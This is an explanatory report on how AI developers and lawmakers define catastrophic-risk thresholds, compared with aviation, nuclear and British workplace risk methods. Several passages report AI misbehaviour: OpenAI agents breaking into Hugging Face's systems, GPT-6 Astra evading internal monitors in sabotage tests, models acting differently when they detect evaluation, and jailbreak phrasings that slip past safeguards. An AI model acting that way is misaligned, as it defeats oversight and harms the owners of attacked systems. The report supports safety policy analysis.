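OpenAI uses 2021 as the baseline for its High threshold in biology. Anthropic states no baseline for CB-1, but its higher threshold, CB-2, which concerns novel weapons, uses the AI models of 2023. Companies consider competitors' models later, when they argue that their own release adds little to the existing danger. Anthropic calls this a marginal risk analysis. If such an argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic requires its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, to approve the risk report.

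A fixed baseline captures the total effect of many small increases in risk. If each developer compares its new model only with the best one already on sale, every release can look harmless while the success rate climbs from 5 to 50 percent. But a 2021 baseline becomes more artificial each year, because testers have to imagine a person who has never used a modern chatbot.

The table gives the thresholds of the two companies that specify the actor and the baseline in most detail.

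| Hazard | Company and level | Who or what acts | Baseline | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known biological or chemical weapons | OpenAI, High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 | Stronger security; misuse safeguards before release |
| | Anthropic, CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree | None stated | ASL-3 protections or better |
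| Novel biological or chemical weapons | OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or the model with equipment and no human | None stated in the threshold | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| | Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Best AI models of 2023 | ASL-3 protections or better for more kinds of use; advice to policymakers |
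| Cyber attack | OpenAI, High | Nobody specified; the model automates attacks or removes other bottlenecks | Existing bottlenecks | Stronger security; safeguards against misuse and against a misaligned model |
| | OpenAI, Critical | The model without human help, or given only a broad goal | None stated | A halt, as above |
| | Anthropic | No threshold | – | – |
| Automated AI research | OpenAI, High | The model as an assistant to every OpenAI researcher | Those researchers in 2024 | Stronger security |
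| | OpenAI, Critical | The model as a superhuman researcher, or as the cause of a fivefold speed-up | Pace of progress in 2024 | A halt, as above |
| | Anthropic | The model in place of all research staff, or as a plausible cause of a doubled pace | Expected pace, and the fastest sustained pace without much AI help | Ambitious security projects, wider logging, outside review of risk reports |

### Hacking and automated research

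Anthropic's lack of a cyber threshold is the widest gap in the table. Its policy has four thresholds, for known weapons, novel weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research. A model could become extremely good at breaking into computers without crossing any of them. Anthropic says the policy covers only its highest-priority catastrophic risks and that it deals with other concerns elsewhere. Google DeepMind does have a cyber threshold. Version 3.0 defined both that threshold and the weapons threshold by additional expected harm at severe scale.

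The layout of OpenAI's cyber threshold also bears on the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. The condition OpenAI relied on, long-range autonomy, is in the column describing the risk. The next column, on safeguards, requires protection against misalignment for large-scale internal use and doesn't repeat the condition. This helps OpenAI's critics, but that column's heading calls the safeguards "risk-specific", which gives OpenAI some support.

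Both companies give numbers for automated research. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it causes a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies that such an improvement took about 20 weeks in 2024. A superhuman research agent would also reach the Critical level, even before any speed-up appeared.

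Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress. In its example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, which multiplies "effective" computing power by nine. At double the pace, two years of progress happen in one, which multiplies it by 81 (9 × 9). Doubling the researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the pace, because research can run into other limits. Anthropic would also treat the threshold as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost.

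If AI shortened OpenAI's 20-week step to eight weeks, the two-and-a-half-fold speed-up would probably cross Anthropic's line but not OpenAI's fivefold line. The comparison is rough because Anthropic measures progress in overall capabilities, while OpenAI measures the time between generations of models.

Anthropic sets a lower threshold than OpenAI but promises a milder response. OpenAI would have to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic promises to delay a model this capable if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and only while it believes it has a significant lead. In other cases, it says it would "strongly consider" a pause.

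### GPT-6 Astra is "Critical" and Claude Opus 5.5 is "CB-1"

Two classifications from 2026 show how hard these labels are to compare. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, the first model it had placed at that level. Anthropic found that its model Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

OpenAI first announced that it could not rule out the Critical level on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It reported a firmer finding on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the test material might have been in the model's training data. It built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and during that test Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate trials run by experts, the model also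 found and exploited unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

OpenAI's "Critical" label for Astra concerns hacking, while Anthropic's "CB-1" label for Opus 5.5 concerns weapons, so the labels don't show which model is more capable in either field. Opus 5.5 might be a better or worse hacker than Astra, but Anthropic's policy has no cyber level that would show this. Critical is also the higher of OpenAI's two levels, whereas CB-1 is the lower of Anthropic's two weapons thresholds, so the nearest counterpart to CB-1 is OpenAI's High rating in biology.

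The second half of Anthropic's finding, "not CB-2", depends on a threshold that Anthropic had revised a few months earlier, in May 2026, to "better track the threat model of concern". According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the old threshold covered models that could help moderately resourced teams with expert backing. To meet the new one, a model must be able to stand in for a world-leading specialist throughout the development of a novel weapon. The July text adds that the consequences could be comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse.

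Anthropic called the revision a clarification, which may be accurate if its staff had always applied the threshold that way. But a model that greatly helped an expert team without replacing the specialist might have met the old wording, and it would not meet the new one. A finding of "not CB-2" in September may therefore not mean the same thing as it did in April.

A model's test results also depend on the company's testing rules. When Astra refused a request during a test of its abilities, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, calls it defensible for OpenAI to prefer overestimating a dangerous ability to missing it. A developer that counted refusals as failures could get a lower score from the same model.

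The Michael Dukakis Institute, which promotes its own registry for such classifications, credits OpenAI with unusually good disclosure. It also points out that OpenAI set the threshold, designed the scale and made the assessment, so nobody outside the company can say how "Critical" corresponds to another developer's levels.

Even within OpenAI, a model's label is only a rough guide to what happens next. Under its framework, OpenAI is to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, OpenAI paused certain training for two weeks, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It restarted its large training run on 28 August, designated Astra Critical on 1 September and released the model on 3 September.

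OpenAI can argue that it had specified the safeguards by then. *Path to Astra* states that they must prevent malicious users from carrying out such attacks and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. But OpenAI set no pass mark for these aims. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with cyber attacks, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. There are other safeguards for when it fails to refuse, but an outsider can't tell from the framework whether 91.5% was enough, or whether 80% would have been.

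In November OpenAI gave a second model, GPT-6 Cyber, the same "Critical" rating and released it to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. So in practice "Critical" has meant release with restrictions rather than "too dangerous to release".

### Fifty deaths, thousands of deaths, or no number

Legislators have mostly based their definitions on the size of the harm and the size of the model. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind the law lists, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape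 from its developer's control.

The statute doesn't count information that the public can already get in similar form from a source other than such a model. This gives the statute a baseline too, and it resembles OpenAI's baseline of 2021 tools more than Anthropic's baseline of 2023 models.

OpenAI sets its threshold for "severe harm" much higher, at the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It says it also has safeguards against smaller harms and chose a high threshold so that the worst risks get enough attention. Anthropic uses what it calls the plain meaning of "catastrophic risk", which covers the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". It declines to adopt any statutory definition in its policy and addresses SB 53 in a separate document.

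An AI-assisted attack that killed 200 people would be catastrophic under the California statute. It would not count as severe harm under OpenAI's definition unless it also caused enormous economic damage, and it would probably not be catastrophic under Anthropic's policy. Anthropic could therefore truthfully report a low catastrophic risk under its own policy and a higher one under the statute, for the same model at the same time.

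The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed set its threshold for harm at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Amendments signed in March 2026 brought the Act closer to California's law. Both states now apply the same two size thresholds (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining frontier model*). A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and developers with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties. California also counts the operations used in later fine-tuning, so a developer can't stay below the computing threshold by splitting the training into stages.

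The European Union's AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage, and it covers much more than mass-casualty attacks. A model that spread discrimination through thousands of products might pose a systemic risk under the Act without posing a catastrophic one under California law.

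The EU presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities behind such risks if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would exceed the EU threshold but neither of the American ones. By June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10²⁵, from 12 developers, and Rijo notes that far fewer exceed 10²⁶.

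Compute limits are practical because operations are easy to count and hard to fake. They determine who has to do the paperwork, but they don't show that a model is dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum instead defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. This relative test adjusts as the technology improves, but a model can stop qualifying because others have overtaken it, even if it is no safer than before.

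"Super intelligence", the newest official term, is still the vaguest. US officials had 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose a federal definition, but they appear not to have published one by early December.

### Which differences matter?

Some of the differences are only in the wording. OpenAI's "known" weapons and Anthropic's "non-novel" ones are the same thing, and a table of equivalents would be enough to reconcile the terms. The two companies' descriptions of a novice look similar too, but they differ slightly. OpenAI's novice has a basic *relevant* technical background, while Anthropic's example is someone with any undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. A civil engineer might therefore fit Anthropic's description but not OpenAI's.

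Differences in measurement are harder to remove. Developers differ in which baseline they use, how they treat refusals, and whether they act when they have proof of a dangerous ability or when they can no longer rule one out. Two companies could therefore fear the same harm and still put the same model on opposite sides of a threshold. Joint test protocols would help. Anthropic admits that it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will be decisive, and that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment "may be very different from another's".

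Companies also differ in how much risk they will accept, and better tests can't settle those differences. OpenAI promises not to deploy a highly capable model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Anthropic promises to explain whether the benefits of its models justify the remaining risks, and its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgement. OpenAI likewise decides for itself what is sufficient, so it can accept a good deal of risk without breaking its promise, even though that promise sounds stricter than Anthropic's. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers told it to carry out sabotage. OpenAI released the model anyway, citing its better behaviour in other tests, but another company with the same results might have waited.

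There is a reasonable case for letting companies' definitions differ. Nobody knows yet which thresholds are right, and common thresholds adopted in 2023 would probably have locked in some poor guesses. Companies also learn from each other's attempts. OpenAI notes that its capability and safeguards reports parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework informed its criteria for choosing which hazards to track. Products differ too. A company that sells a specialised hacking tool to vetted customers needs a more detailed cyber threshold than one that offers a recipe chatbot, and a company that releases open weights has to think harder about safeguards that users can remove.

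This case is strongest for safeguards and test methods, because a company can try something new and find out whether it works. It is much weaker for the severity of the harm and the baseline. The same number of deaths is equally severe whichever company's model contributed to them, and there is little to learn from having one company use a 2021 baseline and another a 2023 baseline. These differences mainly make it harder for a customer or government to compare two models, and easier for a company to pick the comparison that suits it. A developer with strict thresholds may also lose business to one with loose thresholds, even when both describe their models as safe.

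The companies have begun to ask for common rules. Anthropic writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and which cases are adequate. OpenAI wrote in September that standards could create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.

On 30 November OpenAI went further and proposed common capability thresholds, with developers having to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each one, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. It suggested using perplexity, which captures how well a model predicts text, together with other tests as a rough measure of a model's intelligence. Several companies could compute perplexity in the same way, but OpenAI concedes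 that a measure of intelligence does not show whether anyone can control the model. It therefore wants developers to prove, before the first threshold, that they can monitor their systems well enough. Even OpenAI might find this difficult, since it reported in September that Astra was harder to monitor than the model before it.

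## How do aviation, nuclear power and other industries define and measure a hazard?

Aircraft engineers state both the severity of a failure and its frequency. A manufacturer that classes a failure as "catastrophic" has to persuade a regulator that it will happen no more than about once in a billion hours of flight. OpenAI uses "Critical" to describe what a model can do, and Anthropic uses "catastrophic" to describe how bad a harm would be, but neither company specifies a frequency for its term.

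No manufacturer can test a new aeroplane for a billion hours, so engineers calculate the rate of very rare failures from the failure rates of parts. They also follow design rules in case the calculation is wrong. The method has helped to make flying very safe, but it depends on someone classifying each failure correctly.

### Five classes of aircraft failure

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies large aeroplanes in the United States. It classifies a failure by its effect on the aeroplane and the people aboard, regardless of its cause. The classes and limits below come from the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guidance document for manufacturers.

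| Class | Typical effect | How often it may happen | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | Once or more in the life of each aeroplane | About 1 in 1,000 or less |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins or much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | Several times among a number of aeroplanes of the type | About 1 in 100,000 or less |
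| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few other people | A few times in the life of all aeroplanes of the type | About 1 in 10 million or less |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aeroplane | Never, as far as anyone expects, in the life of the type | About 1 in a billion or less |

To reach the figure of one in a billion, the International Federation of Airworthiness starts from the aim of fewer than one accident caused by aircraft systems in 10 million hours. It assumes that a large aeroplane has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, and allows each of them a hundredth of the total.

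A fleet of 1,000 aeroplanes that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years flies 90 million hours in total. A catastrophic failure whose probability is exactly at the limit would have about a 9% chance of happening at least once in that time, which fits the description in the table fairly well.

The FAA requires designers to assume that any single part can fail during a flight, however reliable it is, and to ensure that no such failure would be catastrophic. It also considers a calculation alone generally insufficient to show that a failure is rare enough, because the inputs are uncertain. Manufacturers may use methods other than those in the guidance, but they must still comply with the underlying regulation.

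### One failure in 5,000 demands

Many protective systems, such as the emergency shutdown system of a chemical plant, do nothing for years and then have to work immediately. IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), covers electrical, electronic and computer-based systems of this kind.

An overview by the IEC (2022) uses an example much like the garage's relief valve. The valve must open within two seconds when the pressure reaches 2.6 bar, and it must make a rupture 150 times less likely. The standard calls the second requirement "safety integrity" and sorts it into four safety integrity levels, or SILs:

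| Level | Factor by which the system must reduce the risk |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | More than 10, up to 100 |
| SIL 2 | More than 100, up to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | More than 1,000, up to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | More than 10,000, up to 100,000 |

Pepperl+Fuchs, which makes industrial sensors, explains SIL 1 as at most one dangerous failure in ten demands (occasions when the system has to act), for systems that face no more than one demand a year.

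Suppose the pressure in a chemical vessel rises dangerously once every ten years on average, or 0.1 times a year, and that the vessel explodes each time unless a shutdown system steps in. The operator and the regulator have agreed to tolerate one explosion in 50,000 years, or 0.00002 a year. The largest share of demands on which the system may fail is

0.00002 ÷ 0.1 = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000.

The shutdown system therefore has to reduce the risk by a factor of 5,000, which falls in SIL 3. If the vessel also has a relief valve that fails on 1 demand in 50, and the two systems fail independently, the shutdown system only has to reduce the risk by a factor of 100. That falls in SIL 1, and a SIL 1 system is much easier to build.

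Engineers can't calculate the tolerable rate of explosions in the same way. The IEC defines tolerable risk as what people accept in a given context, based on society's current values.

Failure rates also leave out many causes of failure. Engineers can estimate how often valves will stick because of corrosion, which is a random failure. But a valve that someone set to open at 26 bar instead of 2.6 will fail on every demand, and so will software with the wrong number in it. The IEC calls these systematic failures and cites a study of 34 incidents with control systems, in which 44% of the primary causes lay in the specification. Another 21% arose in design, installation and commissioning, so about two-thirds of the primary causes were present before the systems went into use. The sample is small, but the results help explain why the standard also regulates how people specify, build and change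 a system, and how competent they have to be.

### Why testing can't show very low rates

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* in each trial and the trials are independent. The chance that it passes *n* trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, a tester needs a run of successes so long that a system with rate *p* would have had at most a 5% chance of producing it:

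(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≈ 3/*p* when *p* is small.

The shutdown system would need about 15,000 trials without a failure to show a failure rate below 1 in 5,000. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 with one. By the same rule, showing that an aircraft meets the limit for catastrophic failures would take three billion flight hours without such a failure, which the fleet of 1,000 aeroplanes would need 1,000 years to fly.

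Engineers get around this by measuring larger probabilities and multiplying them. In one of the FAA's examples, an accident requires two failures. The first can stay hidden, but maintenance keeps the chance that it is present at any moment to 1 in 1,000. The second happens about once in a million hours. If the two are independent, they coincide about once in a billion hours. Engineers can check those two input figures against tests and service records.

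The multiplication is not valid if one event causes both failures, such as a fire that burns through two cables in the same duct. Much of aircraft design is meant to prevent such shared failures. Manufacturers fit backup systems, keep them apart, leave safety margins and make parts easy to inspect.

These measures are not enough for complex software, because nobody can test every state it might get into. The FAA then accepts "development assurance", a disciplined process of writing requirements, checking that they are complete and verifying that the design meets them. The process is stricter when a failure would be more severe. It gives the regulator useful evidence of how carefully people built the system, but it does not provide a failure rate.

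### Reactors

Nuclear regulators use a measure called core damage frequency, the estimated number of times per year that a reactor's fuel would suffer serious damage. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's goal is no more than 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, according to a commission document on its safety goals.

Analysts estimate the frequency using probabilistic risk assessment. They list events that could start an accident, estimate how often each one happens, and then work out how the safety systems might respond. For example, a plant might lose outside power 0.05 times a year. Its emergency generators might all fail to start on 1 such occasion in 500, and engineers might then fail to restore power in time on 1 occasion in 10. Multiplying these three numbers gives a frequency of 1 in 100,000 per year for this sequence. The analysts do the same for the other sequences and add up the results.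 In further stages, they estimate how much radioactive material would escape and whom it would harm.

The result is less exact than it looks. The NRC (1999) noted that its goals account for uncertainty only implicitly, by using the mean of a probability distribution. It also told its staff to use the goals as general guidance, not to decide on specific licences. The NRC relies on "defence in depth" to cover what the analysis may have missed. This means several successive barriers and safety margins, meant to protect against deliberate attacks as well as accidents.

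The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and five have suffered severe core damage, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one per 4,000 reactor-years, more than twice the rate the American goal allows. The comparison is crude because the reactors differed in design and only one of the five was in the United States. But the three at Fukushima failed after the same tsunami. Multiplying failure probabilities as if the failures were independent underestimates the risk when they share a cause like this.

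After an event, regulators rate its severity on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which the International Atomic Energy Agency and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced in 1990. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents, with each level roughly ten times more severe than the one below. Raters consider harm to people and the environment, damage to barriers inside the plant, and the loss of safety layers, even if nobody was harmed. Three Mile Island is rated 5, and Chernobyl and Fukushima are rated 7. INES gives no probabilities, so it can't be used to judge whether a plant is safe enough. First ratings can also be wrong, as when Japan rated Fukushima 4, then raised it to 5 within a week and to 7 a month after the tsunami.

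### What Britain counts as tolerable

British law requires most employers to reduce risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), rather than to meet a numerical limit. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, explains in *ALARP "at a glance"* that an employer must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Spending £1 million to spare five people bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 would not. Employers may therefore have to adopt measures that cost more than their benefits are worth, and the larger the risk, the more they may have to spend beyond that value.

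Inspectors usually compare what an employer does with recognised good practice. When a technology is too new for good practice to be well established, the employer has to follow what exists and then weigh each further measure against its cost.

Numbers come in at the edges. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001, divides risks into unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable ones. For an individual's chance of dying in a year, the main limits are:

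- 1 in 1,000 for workers, above which the risk is unacceptable for all but exceptional groups
- 1 in 10,000 for members of the public on whom someone else imposes the risk
- 1 in a million, below which the risk is broadly acceptable for both

The limit for a single accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 or more people is a probability of 1 in 5,000 per year. California's SB 53 uses a similar death threshold but sets no probability. Two companies could agree on that threshold but still disagree by a factor of a thousand about how likely such an event has to be before it matters.

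British officials based the 50-death limit on a study of the industrial sites at Canvey Island on the Thames rather than on a theory. Parliament had discussed the risks from those sites, and ministers had judged them just tolerable after improvements. The broader framework grew out of a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. In 1986 the inquiry's inspector, Sir Frank Layfield, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk so that the public, experts and Parliament could respond. HSE still relies on the framework and wrote in 2025 that it did not intend to change the principles.

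HSE admits that its limits on individual risk "rarely bite", since most industries do much better. In 1999/2000 about 1 construction worker in 21,000 died at work, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. HSE also acts on some risks that its figures would suggest are too low to need action. The public's yearly risk of death from gas was about 1 in 1.5 million, but inspectors still took action against landlords who skipped cheap safety checks.

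### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX of the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea. On 10 March 2019 another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed near Addis Ababa. The two accidents killed 346 people. In both, a sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, so software called MCAS repeatedly adjusted the tail to push the nose down.

Boeing classed an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two classes below "catastrophic". It assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds, and that they would pull back on the controls, correct the tail with a switch and, if necessary, cut off the motor that moved it. The classification was reasonable on those assumptions, and so was a design in which MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. If Boeing had classed the failure as catastrophic, the rule on single failures would have excluded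 that design.

The US National Transportation Safety Board examined the assumption in a September 2019 report. Boeing had tested the assumption in a simulator by moving the tail, but had not simulated the sensor fault that would make MCAS move it. The test pilots therefore didn't have to cope with a shaking control column and warnings about speed and altitude at the same time, as the crews of the two flights did.

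Indonesia's investigators concluded in October 2019 that Boeing's assumptions about pilots were consistent with industry guidelines but wrong. In September 2020, a committee of the US House of Representatives found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had called the outcome catastrophic. The committee also found that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA, and it called the FAA's oversight grossly insufficient.

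The mistake was classifying an MCAS failure as major. Engineers could have shown correctly that MCAS met the limit for that class, and the aeroplane would have been just as dangerous. During development, Boeing also increased how far MCAS could move the tail, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, so a classification that was fair for the first version could be wrong for the second.

Congress changed the law in 2020, and the FAA's 2024 guidance gives more weight to pilots' response times. A manufacturer that relies on pilots to act has to verify that they will recognise the warning and have a reasonable chance of responding in time. If it can't verify this, it has to change the system or the task. The FAA still does not ask for a probability of pilot error, because it does not consider such estimates feasible.

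### What carries over to AI

Some AI failures are easier to measure than valve failures, because a developer can send a model 30,000 test requests in a day at little cost. Under the 3/*p* rule, about 60 refusals in a row would be enough to show that a model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, which was xAI's limit. What happens after the model answers is much harder to estimate, because nobody has a record of how many people who received dangerous help went on to build a weapon.

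Deliberate misuse is a deeper problem because it makes the trials unrepresentative. Unlike rising pressure in a valve, attackers search for weak spots. If one of them finds a phrasing that gets past a model's safeguards, it may work nearly every time, and others can copy it. A model that refused 30,000 ordinary requests could then fail the first time someone tries a phrasing they found on a forum.

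This also affects calculations that multiply the failure rates of safeguards. GPT-6 Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of cyber misuse. Suppose a separate filter misses 1 harmful request in 100. If the two fail independently, about 1 request in 1,200 gets through. If the wording that gets past the filter also gets past the model, 1 in 100 gets through. A tester would have to attack both safeguards together to find out which figure is more accurate.

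For sabotage, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes the attackers a plant must be able to defeat, including their numbers, weapons and possible help from insiders, rather than using a frequency of attacks. It calls this description the design basis threat. AI companies do much the same when they set thresholds for a "novice" or a well-funded team, but each company describes its own attacker.

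Frequent changes between versions also make it harder to build up a safety record for an AI model. An aircraft manufacturer builds one approved design for years and has to assess any modifications, so flight hours on that design accumulate. An AI company may replace its best model after a few months and adjust the safeguards in between. The FAA accepts service experience from other aeroplanes only if the manufacturer can show that the experience is valid for the new one. A developer that wants credit for a year of safe use of an earlier model ought to explain why the new model would behave the same way.

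Tests can also differ from real use, as they did at Boeing, and an AI model can respond to the difference. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could distinguish test conversations from real ones much better than chance, though less well than people could. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), written by a large group of experts chaired by Yoshua Bengio, warned that this had become more common. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to run cleanly only during emissions checks, and a model can similarly behave better during tests without anyone intending it. Running more tests of the same kind would not reveal the problem.

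Other parts of the older methods carry over. A company can define severity classes and require more than one safeguard between a user and a catastrophe. It can also copy the FAA's approach to evacuation equipment. The FAA could not define suitable scenarios for calculating probabilities for this equipment, so it exempts it from the probability limits and instead requires particular design features or reliability tests.

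### Should AI have numerical risk limits?

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI developers should begin, as other dangerous industries do, by setting a tolerable level of risk. A developer would then translate that level into measurable thresholds, such as a score on a test of hacking ability, and specify how well the safeguards must work once a model reaches that score. So even advocates of numerical risk limits expect companies to use capability thresholds from day to day, but they want to see how a company derived them.

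The case for putting a number on the risk is strong in principle. A company that sets its threshold at "meaningful help to a novice" has decided that the risk below that point is acceptable, but it hasn't said how large it thinks that risk is. If it gave a number, a government could reject the risk as too high, and a customer could compare two developers. The decision about how much risk to tolerate could also move from the company to the public, as it partly did with Canvey Island.

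In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate the risk of AI-assisted cyber attacks. They built nine risk models that break an attack into steps, and asked experts how an AI system's test score would change the number of attackers, their chance of success and the damage. They combined the answers by simulation, which gives a range instead of a single figure. The method resembles a nuclear risk assessment, but it uses expert opinion where a nuclear analyst could often use records of pump failures.

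Such a range can be very wide. Suppose experts estimate that 1 to 100 groups a year will attempt a mass-casualty attack with a certain model's help, that the model has a 1% to 50% chance of giving a group decisive help, and that a group with such help has a 0.1% to 10% chance of succeeding. Multiplying the low figures gives one attack in 100,000 years, and multiplying the high ones gives five a year. Britain's limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for an accident with 50 deaths lies well inside that range, so the estimate can't be used to tell whether the model passes.

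Defenders of capability thresholds argue that testers can already find out whether a model helps a novice with a laboratory task, and that a company can use a threshold on that result to decide when to act. A firm risk figure seems even further off, since Anthropic can't yet say which evaluations will be decisive. OpenAI's November proposal was also for common capability thresholds. A developer under commercial pressure might adjust uncertain inputs until the estimated risk fell below the limit, and readers might trust a figure with two decimal places more than an admission that the risk is unknown.

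*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes a compromise in which companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions until risk estimates improve. Google DeepMind moved partway towards this when it defined thresholds by expected harm, though it gave no figure.

The compromise seems right for rare attacks with many deaths. It also fits how the older industries use their numbers, since the NRC does not license a reactor on its core damage frequency alone and the FAA wants engineering judgement alongside the calculation. Uncertainty in the estimates is also less of an objection to setting a tolerable level. A government can decide that a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of 50 deaths is too high before anyone can estimate the risk of a particular model.

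For more frequent failures, companies could start using measured rates now. A developer can count how often its AI agents enter computer systems without permission and record how many hours the agents work. If a company promised fewer than one such entry per 100,000 agent-hours, it would need about 300,000 hours without one to support the claim at 95% confidence. A developer that runs 1,000 agents around the clock would collect those hours in less than two weeks, but its monitoring would have to detect any entries, and it would have to start again after a major change to the model.

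## When have voluntary safety schemes in other industries worked?

A company that promises a low rate of break-ins by its AI agents still has to count them honestly and act on the results. Voluntary schemes in other industries have a mixed record on this. Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's programme, did not lead its members to cut pollution faster than other companies. The US nuclear industry's own inspectorate appears to have done much better, but it was backed by a government regulator. The best evidence on auditors comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where auditors reported far more truthfully once the factories they inspected no longer chose and paid them.

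### Why careless companies join

Researchers often describe a voluntary scheme as a club. Members take on a burden, such as cleaning up their factories, and in return share a good reputation that outsiders don't get.

Suppose ten chemical companies can join a scheme whose logo is worth $3 million a year to each member, as long as buyers believe that every member controls its pollution. Meeting the scheme's code would cost a careful company $1 million a year, because it already does most of what the code requires. It would cost a careless company $5 million. If an inspector checks every member, the careful companies join and gain $2 million each, while the careless ones stay out because they would lose $2 million.

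If nobody checks, a careless company can fill in the forms for $100,000 and gain $2.9 million. Suppose five careless companies do this, buyers find out, and the logo's value halves. A careful company now gains $500,000 if it follows the code and $1.4 million if it only fills in the forms. If the careful companies also stop following the code, the logo becomes worthless.

A voluntary scheme can attract companies with poor records to hide, which economists call *adverse selection*. Members can also relax their efforts after joining, which is called *moral hazard*. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) adds that a scheme can act as a "smoke screen". Without a scheme, companies would respond to public pressure in different ways, and outsiders could learn something from the differences. When companies all sign the same code, they look alike, and after an accident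 a member can cite its membership as proof that it was not negligent.

Careful companies still have good reasons to want a scheme. Lenox (2004) explains in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that one company's failure often harms the whole industry. Jennifer Nash studied the codes of American trade associations and found that associations imposed them only in industries that the public considered untrustworthy or inherently unsafe. The AI industry is arguably in that position after the incidents of 2026.

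A scheme might also work without formal penalties. King and Lenox describe how the head of a lagging company may feel embarrassed in a closed meeting with other chief executives, how managers may come to accept new norms, and how companies can learn from each other cheaper ways to cut waste. However, *Policing pollution*, a study of the chemical industry for Australia's Criminology Research Council, suggested that most companies may comply only if someone forces the free-riding minority to comply too.

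### Responsible Care

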